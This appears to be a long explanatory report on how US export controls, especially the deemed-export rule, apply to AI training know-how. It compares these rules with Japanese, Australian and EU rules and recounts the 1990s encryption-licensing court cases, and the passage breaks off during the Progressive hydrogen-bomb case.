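# Export Controls and Deemed-Export Rules Applied to AI Training Know-How

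## Export controls and what counts as AI know-how

An export control requires a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain things to certain recipients abroad. Governments long used these controls mainly to keep weapons out of the wrong hands. Today they also cover "dual-use" items, which are commercial products with military applications, such as drones, satellite equipment and advanced computer chips. In recent years both the United States and China have tried to extend controls to artificial intelligence. Some of these attempts concern know-how, the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train an AI system, rather than hardware or finished systems. This knowledge may be in documents, in code or in the heads of the people who do the work.

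As *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains, the US Treasury runs economic sanctions, the State Department licenses arms exports, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Most American attempts to control AI exports have used the EAR.

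### How a control works

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons project.

To classify an item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, such as electronics or computers, and BIS splits each into five product groups: finished equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* gives the example of 0A979, which covers police helmets and shields. In January 2025 BIS created the code 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights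 are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS never enforced that entry and announced its withdrawal four months later.

Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up the reason and the destination on a grid called the Country Chart. An X in the cell means the export needs a licence, unless a standing exception applies.

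Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the recipient and the use. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, advanced chips now need a licence to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. The rule also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This restriction does not apply to a data centre that runs only a shop's product recommendations for such a company.

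Most items are not on the Commerce Control List, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can still apply to them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers every item in the United States, every item of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain enough controlled American content or come directly from specified American technology. It excludes published information and research meant for publication. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the list are designated EAR99, which BIS calls a "basket". They can usually be exported without a licence, but may need one if they are going to an embargoed country, to a recipient under restrictions, or into a prohibited use such as a weapons programme.

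An unpublished AI training method that fits no entry on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99, so an American company can generally send it to a customer or subsidiary abroad without a license. Cremean notes that, as of late 2025, American controls on AI applied mainly to hardware, and the few that covered AI software were narrow.

BIS's *Penalties* gives the criminal maximum as 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting and impose an administrative fine of $374,474 per violation (a January 2025 figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Large fines tend to come from large shipments. In 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for exports to a company on a government blacklist. A conversation about training methods has no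 invoice, so basing the fine on transaction value may add little. The flat sum is small compared with what a leading AI company spends on research. Even for ordinary goods, the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes an American official who considers the fines too low to deter violations.

### Commodities, software and technology

The EAR cover physical commodities, software and technology. BIS defines "technology" more narrowly than everyday speech does, as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as repair. The information may take any form, including speech, drawings and whatever a visitor can learn by looking, so an engineer can export technology by telephone. BIS also treats sharing technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. "Software" means programs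 stored in some tangible medium, including source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write.

A control on technology normally covers only the technology "required" for a listed product, which BIS limits to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. The regulations give the example of an imaginary product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 or more. Only D and E are "required", so the control does not cover A, B and C, even though the product cannot be built without them.

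This test would fit AI poorly. Suppose BIS listed all models above a certain size and then controlled the technology required to make them. Training a very large model uses much of the same know-how as training a small one, including the same kinds of data cleaning, the same optimisation algorithms and often the same code. The portion peculiar to large models might be limited to keeping tens of thousands of chips working together and choosing settings that keep training stable at that scale. That know-how is valuable, but it is only part of what a rival would want.

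### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The table below breaks down what goes into one. The last column shows how the EAR's definitions apply, which is in some places a matter of interpretation.

| Ingredient | What it is | How it crosses a border | Place in the EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that carry out the training arithmetic | In a crate; or they stay put and a foreign customer rents them online | Commodity |
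| Data | Text, images, code and human ratings from which the model learns | As files, over a network or on drives | Outside the EAR if published; unclear for private collections |
| Weights | The numbers the model learns | As one very large file | Technology, under the 2025 entry |
| Source code | Programs that prepare the data and run the training | As a copy of the company's code repository | Software |
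| Written recipes | Data mixtures, training settings, reinforcement-learning methods, infrastructure designs | In a document, a message, a photograph of a screen or a conversation | Technology |
| Tacit skill | Judgement that engineers build up by training many models | With a person who moves, changes jobs or gives advice on a call | Technology, at most, once the person tells or shows it |

Know-how here means source code, recipes and skill. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, draws a similar boundary and leaves out weights and raw datasets. It sorts techniques by the stage at which developers use them. Some, such as network design and data-cleaning methods, belong to the main training run. Others later turn the raw model into a useful one, often cheaply. A third group makes the finished model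 faster or better in operation.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run it immediately, whereas one who steals a training recipe must first train a model. But with enough chips, data and engineers, the thief can apply the recipe to every model they build from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some techniques more strategically valuable than any single model.

A model's weights also do not reveal the full recipe for training it. Many companies publish their models' weights but withhold the data and training details. *Puro-2B* (2026), an account of training a small model on a tight budget, points out that outsiders then cannot reconstruct the run. A few projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, release much more, including training data and intermediate versions of the model, and these releases give an idea of how much a full recipe contains.

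The important part of a recipe can still be very short. Take reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect good answers written by people, and train the model to imitate them.
2. Have the model write several answers to the same question, and ask people which they prefer. Train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that matches those preferences. In practice this means minimising −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ the score of the rejected one, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability.
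3. Adjust the first model by trial and error so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The quantity to maximise is, on average, r − β log(p/p₀), where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the new and the old model give to an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

With the value of β, the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the weights), the number of comparisons and the instructions for the human raters added, the whole recipe fits on a page, and it has been public for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a rival who obtained it before publication would have gained no working model but could have improved every later one. Other know-how takes up more space, and a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But the researchers found no strong link between how valuable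 a technique is and how hard it is to steal. Workshop participants told them that some of the most important ideas could leak through a chat at a party.

A written training recipe does not cover everything. Someone has to notice that the reward model has started scoring long answers above good ones, or decide whether a sudden jump in the error rate justifies stopping a run that costs millions of dollars. People learn these skills through practice and mostly take them along when they leave. The same recipe often exists in code, in an internal document and in several people's memories, so restricting one copy does little to control the others.

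Chinese practice may reach further into this last category. In *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide for AI companies expanding abroad, 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) of the Beijing law firm Han Kun warn that moving a whole research team out of China can count as a technology export if the foreign company ends up with algorithms or training frameworks the team developed in China. In their experience, officials are focusing less on whether files have left the country and more on whether a capability has in substance left.

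### Training compute

Because know-how is so hard to measure, regulators have often fallen back on something they can count: training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, plus about four to work out how to correct the parameter afterwards.

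A hypothetical model that uses 400 billion parameters per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens would require an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. This is just above 10²⁶, a threshold used in several rules, including the 2025 entry for model weights. With half the training data, the model would fall below the threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts towards N.

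Better know-how makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a developer could match the hypothetical model two years later with an eighth of the compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the threshold.

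The estimate also leaves out the experiments developers run to find a good recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A competitor that obtained the finished recipe could skip many of those trials.

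How much this matters probably depends on who the competitor is. Mertens and Thompson (2026) found that differences in training compute explain 80–90% of the differences in performance among frontier models, which leaves fairly little for secret techniques to explain. Away from the frontier, proprietary methods and shared progress substantially cut the compute needed to reach a given capability. These findings suggest that know-how would help a developer trying to catch up with a limited supply of chips more than it would help one trying to take the lead.

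### Why control know-how, and why doubt it

Supporters of controls worry that a hostile state, or a company that takes less care over safety, could use others' techniques to reach dangerous capabilities sooner than it would alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that secret techniques could let others train powerful models with fewer resources, and that governments may need to restrict what developers publish and help them protect what they keep secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the precedent of weapons of mass destruction, where states have long kept sensitive knowledge from spreading. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed hacking and insiders among the ways Chinese companies might obtain American techniques, but warned against assuming that their progress rests only on theft.

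Doubters mostly question whether such controls can work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that expertise moves with people regardless of their contracts, and notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Others think there is less to protect than companies suggest. The essay *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies do not have much "secret sauce", since models with published weights are not far behind the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap could be short because the leading companies have few secrets, because others quickly rediscover them, or because the secrets leak, and export controls could help only with leaks.

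## The deemed-export rule: sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States

The deemed-export rule determines when an American AI company needs a government licence to share technology with the foreign researchers it employs. Under the rule, a conversation with a Chinese national in a San Francisco office can count as an export to China. Companies rarely need a licence to share general AI training methods, because BIS has never listed those methods. The rule still matters because it is the main US legal tool for controlling knowledge that passes between colleagues, and BIS could apply it to training methods by listing them.

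### What counts as a release, and to whom

BIS defines a deemed export as the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. A company can therefore let a foreign engineer run a program even if it would need a licence to show them the source code.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares that information with them in speech or writing. Walking a foreign visitor past a rack of servers probably releases nothing, but explaining the design to them at a whiteboard may be an export. Handing over a password can also require a licence if the person doing so knows that it will lead to an unlicensed release. Access to properly encrypted files is not in itself a release.

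A foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected person, such as a refugee. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule covers all foreign persons, including tourists, students, diplomats and employees on work visas. It can therefore apply to one Chinese citizen but not to a Chinese colleague who has a green card.

The deemed-export rule goes by the country where the person most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and so does a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada. The American arms-export rules, known as ITAR, are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residency.

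The EAR were once vaguer on this point. An older text, which the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces, referred to the person's "home country or countries". BIS already used the most recent citizenship or residency in practice, but in 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended using country of birth instead, out of concern that someone could acquire a friendlier passport while keeping close ties to their first country. The change would have treated a Canadian who had left Iran as a small child as Iranian. BIS asked for public comments in 2005, received hundreds, many of them from universities, and kept the existing test in 2006. One argument for that test is that people choose a later citizenship but not their birthplace. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote the current definitions into the regulations.

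The rule also applies to American technology abroad. If a lab's London office shows listed technology to a Chinese colleague, that counts as a "deemed reexport" to China. But BIS lets a foreign employer with permission to hold the technology share it with a regular employee from another country if it meets several conditions. One way to meet them is to have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and to screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, such as regular travel there or a salary from there. Employers inside the United States do not have this option and have to go mainly by citizenship and residency.

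### Which technology needs a licence

The rule applies to any technology subject to the EAR, but a company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the foreign national's country. In most cases, it would need one only if an entry on the Commerce Control List covers the technology. Most entries cover only "required" technology, which is the information that takes a product past the controlled threshold.

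The definition of "use" is also narrow. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* lists operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS reads the "and" literally, so information is "use" technology only if it covers all six. Teaching a foreign student to operate a listed machine does not normally meet this test. In 2004 the inspector general proposed replacing "and" with "or", but BIS rejected this along with the birthplace proposal. Some entries name individual activities, such as operation alone, and any one of those is enough.

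No ECCN covers general methods of training AI models. The closest entry is 4E091, which BIS created in 2025 to cover model weights but not the methods that produced them. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) explains that BIS dropped the entry informally, without amending the regulations. The entry's licence requirement therefore still appeared in eCFR's *Regional stability*, a section of the EAR, in June 2026. Even as written, that requirement exempts deemed exports to regular employees of companies with headquarters in approved countries.

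Some legal advice suggests a wider reach. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a guide for employers, includes "certain AI model training parameters" among the things that may need government authorisation before a foreign employee sees them. The guide gives no ECCN for these. The claim fits 4E091 if "parameters" means weights, but no entry supports it if the word means settings such as learning rates.

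The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can quickly change what the rule covers by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List or by writing to a single company. It wrote to a company in June 2026, issuing a temporary order on two Claude models that also applied to the developer's own foreign staff.

### The exemption for advanced chips

BIS controls AI chips much more tightly than AI training methods, yet its main advanced-chip rules exempt deemed exports. The eCFR text requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the technology for developing and producing them, to China, but exempts releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. An American chip designer can therefore show a Chinese employee in California some drawings that it would need a licence to email to Shanghai. The employee would still need a licence to pass those drawings to a colleague in China.

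This exemption dates from October 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, BIS and the other agencies gave two reasons for it: licensing could damage American companies' innovation and technological lead, and companies already had strong incentives to guard their designs because a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution.

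BIS was stricter with the items it added in September 2024, which include certain quantum-computing parts and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips. Companies can share much of this technology with most foreign employees without a licence, but they need one to share it with newly hired citizens of China and some other countries. Most staff already employed on 6 September 2024 keep their access, though separate terms apply to gate-all-around technology.

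The Commerce Department's inspector general has twice raised concerns about the 2022 exemption. *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023), an alert to BIS, warned that the exemption could let technology reach China's military. The full audit that followed, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), examined 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS had approved for exports to China over five years and found no improper approvals. If the sample was random, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%.

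The auditors were more critical about releases that require no application. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that they found BIS had no programme for checking whether companies' internal controls worked, though they did not dispute the exemption. The inspector general had already recommended a plan to reduce the risk, but BIS had declined to make one, apparently because it considered company controls and its own outreach sufficient. The auditors repeated the recommendation and asked for an action plan within 60 days.

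The agencies' argument about incentives has some merit. A chip company wants to keep its designs from a Chinese competitor, but it has less reason to prevent a loss that harms national security without harming its sales. Government inspection would be most useful in those cases. The same would apply to AI labs if BIS relied on them to protect training methods.

### Published information and fundamental research

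Much technical information, including most published technology, falls outside the EAR. BIS treats unclassified technology as published once anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. A manuscript sent to a journal also counts as published if the author intends the content to become public once accepted. Some encryption software and files that let a machine make firearm parts remain subject to the EAR even when published. The EAR also do not cover the contents of published patents or ordinary university courses.

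A second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that they intend to publish are outside the EAR even before publication, so a professor can discuss unfinished work with a Chinese doctoral student. BIS says the exclusion applies even if no journal accepts the paper.

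This exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. American officials worried that the Soviet Union was exploiting open university research, while many scientists argued that openness helped the United States more than it helped the Soviets. NSDD-189 largely reflected the scientists' position. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify research if national security required control. The directive distinguished fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves.

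The exclusion covers what researchers produce but not everything they receive. If a company lends a university a confidential chip design for a project, the design remains subject to the EAR even though the resulting paper is not. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* also warns staff that the exclusion does not apply if they have accepted limits on publication or on team members' citizenship. A laboratory that bars foreign nationals from a project as a precaution can therefore lose the exclusion.

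Companies can also do fundamental research, but a leading AI lab may struggle to qualify because its researchers must be free to publish. Under the EAR, a review before publication does not disqualify research if the review's only purpose is to protect patent rights or a sponsor's confidential information. If managers can block a paper because it would help competitors, its contents do not appear to qualify until the managers approve its release. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR.

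### Publishing frees technology, and secrecy brings it under the rules

Because of these exclusions, a company can usually post listed technology online, where anyone in China can read it, even if it would need a licence to explain the same technology to one Chinese employee. Publishing unclassified information removes it from the EAR, with exceptions such as encryption. BIS could therefore list a training method and still be unable to use the listing to stop its owner from publishing it.

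As AI labs have published less, more of their know-how has become subject to the EAR. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model, disclosed the model's size, data mixture and main training settings, so that information is not subject to the EAR. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 disclosed none of these, so the unpublished details are. The change has had little practical effect so far because those details are EAR99. But if such know-how were added to the Commerce Control List, the new controls would cover far more than they would have in 2020.

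One objection to a listing is that it could encourage labs to publish, since publication would free them from licensing. This seems unlikely for the most valuable methods, because publishing would give them to all of a lab's competitors. But a lab unsure whether to publish a minor technique might well do so if keeping it secret meant applying for a licence for every Chinese colleague on the team.

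### An example with four disclosures

Suppose a San Francisco AI lab hired a Chinese citizen in 2026. The employee has a work visa but no green card, and has never held citizenship or permanent residency outside China. A manager shows them four things.

1. A published paper on training language models. The lab needs no licence, because published information is not subject to the EAR. It makes no difference how useful the paper would be to a Chinese company.

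2. An unpublished training recipe, with data mixtures, learning rates and reinforcement-learning methods. The recipe is subject to the EAR if the lab intends to keep it secret, and showing it is technically a deemed export to China. But it matches no ECCN, so it is EAR99 and the lab ordinarily needs no licence. That would change if BIS listed such recipes or sent the lab an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company. It could also change if the lab knew that the employee would use the recipe for a prohibited purpose, such as a weapons programme.

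3. The design of an advanced AI chip that BIS lists. The lab would need a licence to send the design to China, but the October 2022 exemption lets it show the design to the employee in San Francisco. The exemption removes only the licence requirements in the advanced-chip rules, however. The design may also match an older entry, such as 3E002 on certain high-performance processor cores, which BIS controls for national security reasons. The lab would then need a licence after all. It would also need one for gate-all-around production technology.

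4. Source code that BIS lists for certain quantum-computing equipment. The lab needs a licence, because the exemption for this code does not extend to newly hired Chinese citizens. It could let the employee run the compiled program without making a deemed export. The lab's own source code for training models is a different case. It matches no entry, so the lab can treat it like the recipe.

If the employee obtained a green card, they would no longer be a foreign person under the EAR. The lab could then show them all four without a licence, even if their knowledge, contacts and loyalties had not changed. The rule uses immigration status as a rough measure of risk, partly because a company can check it easily.

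The controls also apply unevenly. The recipe may be the most valuable of the four items to a lab trying to keep its lead over Chinese competitors, yet the employee can read it on their first day.

### Applying for a licence

An employer often has to consider the rule before a foreign worker starts. Upadhyay explains that a company applying for an H-1B visa, a common work visa for skilled staff, must certify on Form I-129 either that it needs no export licence to share its technology with the worker or that it will get one before sharing it. The company usually won't need a licence for someone who will work only on general AI training.

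Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes the licensing process. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. BIS may approve the application with conditions, such as a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. Some standing exceptions allow releases to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens.

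BIS can refer an application to other agencies, which then have 30 days to respond, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by CSIS, a Washington research organisation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. The law sets a general limit of 90 days, although the count can pause while officials wait for the applicant to answer.

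BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives figures for licensing as a whole, but its main text does not break out deemed exports by number of applications, approval rate or nationality. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in an average of 62 days, up from 60 days in 2024. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them.

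People disagree about whether the 62-day average is fast. BIS says it is, because it is well under 90 days and the year included a 43-day government shutdown. A letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July 2026 cites the same average as evidence of serious delay. The letter also notes that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff, and cites reports that BIS is holding some routine applications indefinitely. Both accounts could be right, since a tolerable average can include some very long waits. A company that wants to hire a particular researcher will care about the chance of such a wait.

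Applications involving China have taken longer and been less likely to succeed. Reuters reported that in fiscal 2022 they took 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications, and that the government approved 69.9% of them. UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (2023) quotes a Commerce official who said about 26% were denied or returned without action, in a count that explicitly includes deemed exports. The share refused is lower, because BIS also returns applications when a company turns out not to need a licence. Both sources' figures mix goods with technology, so they are only a rough guide to an individual researcher's chances.

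A 2011 report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, focused on deemed exports and concluded that the Commerce Department needed to do more to prevent unauthorised releases to foreign nationals. A later GAO audit examined BIS's licensing resources and workforce planning over fiscal years 2013 to 2024, but it was not specific to deemed exports.

### Japan, Australia and the European Union

Some American allies have adopted similar rules. Japan long controlled the transfer of listed technology to non-residents, but companies and universities could share it freely with foreigners who had been in the country for six months or had taken a job there, because they counted as residents. Since May 2022, Japan has also required a licence to share it with certain residents under strong foreign influence. These are people who work for a foreign government or company, receive a large part of their income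 from a foreign government, or act on a foreign government's instructions in Japan.

The Japanese rule is based on a person's employer and sources of income rather than nationality. A Chinese researcher whose only employer and source of income is a Japanese company would normally fall outside it, while a Japanese professor with a large salary from a Chinese state programme could fall within it. This test is closer to the actual risk than the American one. It is also harder to apply, because an employer can check a passport but often has to rely on staff to disclose their outside income.

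Australia's rule is more like the American one. Until 2024 its controls on intangible transfers mainly covered technology supplied from Australia to a person abroad. A law that took effect in September 2024 made it an offence to supply listed military or dual-use technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. Australian citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The law exempts fundamental research and many transfers to the United States, to Britain, and to people from about two dozen friendly countries, which do not include China.

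The Japanese and Australian controls apply to listed technology, and both countries' lists largely follow lists agreed by groups of exporting countries. Those shared lists have no entry for general AI training methods, so the recipe in the San Francisco example would probably need no licence in Tokyo or Sydney either.

The European Union has no general deemed-export rule. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use items covers sending listed technology out of the EU, including by email or telephone, but a German company can usually explain that technology to a Chinese employee in Munich without an export licence. A narrow exception covers technical assistance with listed items given to residents of non-EU countries who are visiting the EU temporarily. The provider needs authorisation if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that the items are for a weapons of mass destruction programme or certain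 military uses.

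## Cryptography in the 1990s: licences for publishing code

Under today's EAR, publishing a technology usually frees it from control, but in the 1990s the United States made a large exception for encryption. Americans needed a government licence to post encryption source code on a website, even if the code was only for teaching. Programmers and academics challenged this rule in court, and their cases are still the main guide to how far the US government can go in licensing technical ideas.

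### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996 the State Department controlled encryption under its arms-export rules, the ITAR. The rules' Munitions List included tanks, body armour and any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", as Judge Richey noted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Officials argued that if strong encryption spread abroad, foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could hide their messages from US intelligence.

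The best-known target of these rules was Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer who wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. In June 1991 someone posted PGP to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups that people could read from abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegal export. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), he maintained throughout that someone else had put the program online. In January 1996 the prosecutors announced that they would not charge anyone and declined to explain why. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book about PGP, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* that there was still no clear ruling on whether posting software online counted as exporting it.

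Meanwhile, anyone could legally send the same code abroad on paper. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997, supporters shipped a newer version's code to Europe in printed volumes, and volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

The government relaxed the controls in two main steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the EAR. Exporters still needed a licence for most encryption software in electronic form, and the new rules treated posting it online as an export unless the poster took steps to keep foreigners out. Printed code stayed exempt, although officials reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan. The larger change came in January 2000, after years of complaints from American software companies that the controls were costing them sales. People could then post source code publicly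 if they notified the government, and companies could sell most retail encryption products abroad after a single technical review.

### Why a licence to publish faces a stricter test

A "prior restraint" is a court order or licensing system that stops people from speaking, rather than penalizing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, partly because people who need an official's permission tend to avoid saying anything that might annoy the official.

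A licence to ship a machine does not normally raise this problem, and courts rarely second-guess which machines officials choose to control. Even a rule that restricts some speech can survive if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. This is the usual test, and it comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about burning draft cards.

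A licence to publish has to meet stricter conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court named three safeguards: officials must decide within a short, fixed time; the applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling; and the censor must go to court and prove that suppression is justified. Judges disagree about whether every licensing system needs the third. The government can also defend a prior restraint on national security grounds, but it then has to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. This standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

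The government's own lawyers had warned that export licensing could fail these tests. A 1978 Justice Department opinion, reproduced in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that licensing the publication of cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional without meaningful safeguards. In 1981 the department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* examined a proposal closer to the deemed-export rule, and found a considerable likelihood that courts would strike down the planned licensing of technical data for foreign nationals. It added that the rules could cover far more if they punished harmful disclosures afterwards instead of requiring permission first.

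### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code. Officials said the book needed no licence. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and they classified it as a munition.

Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Judge Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. Karn could still bring a constitutional challenge, and in considering it Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code was protected speech. He applied the O'Brien test because the government was restricting the diskette for what it could do rather than for the ideas it expressed. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh this objection because he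 considered it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since typing or scanning the code took more effort than using the diskette. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the controls had moved to the Commerce Department.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he designed an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption method in less than four pages of code. Bernstein asked whether he could publish the code, an academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped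 the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code also controls a computer, but she thought this did not remove its protection. She also criticised the licensing system. Officials had no clear criteria for refusing a licence and could escape the 90-day limit for decisions by referring the application to the President, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

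The panel held that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. She did not say that all software was speech, and she left open the status of compiled object code. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate harm to national security, so the panel did not rule on that question. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption code was mainly a tool, since most people who export it want to hide messages rather than discuss how it works.

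In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favour (Hug, 1999). The larger group never ruled. Later accounts differ on whether the case ended in a settlement or a government withdrawal. The opinion binds no court, but other judges have cited it widely.

The third challenger, Peter Junger, was a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. A district court ruled that the code was too functional to count as protected speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision. *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) held that the First Amendment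 protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The code's function still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and the government has to show that the harm it fears is real. The Sixth Circuit left the controls in place and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the looser rules of January 2000.

Of the two appeals-court rulings on encryption code, therefore, only *Junger* still stands, and it allows the government to argue that national security outweighs free speech. Neither court decided whether a better-designed licensing system would be constitutional. BIS would have trouble designing one because ECRA, much like the older law, exempts most of the agency's decisions from ordinary court review.

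### The hydrogen bomb article

The strongest American precedent for suppressing a technical idea predates these cases. In March 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons design is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment someone thinks of it.

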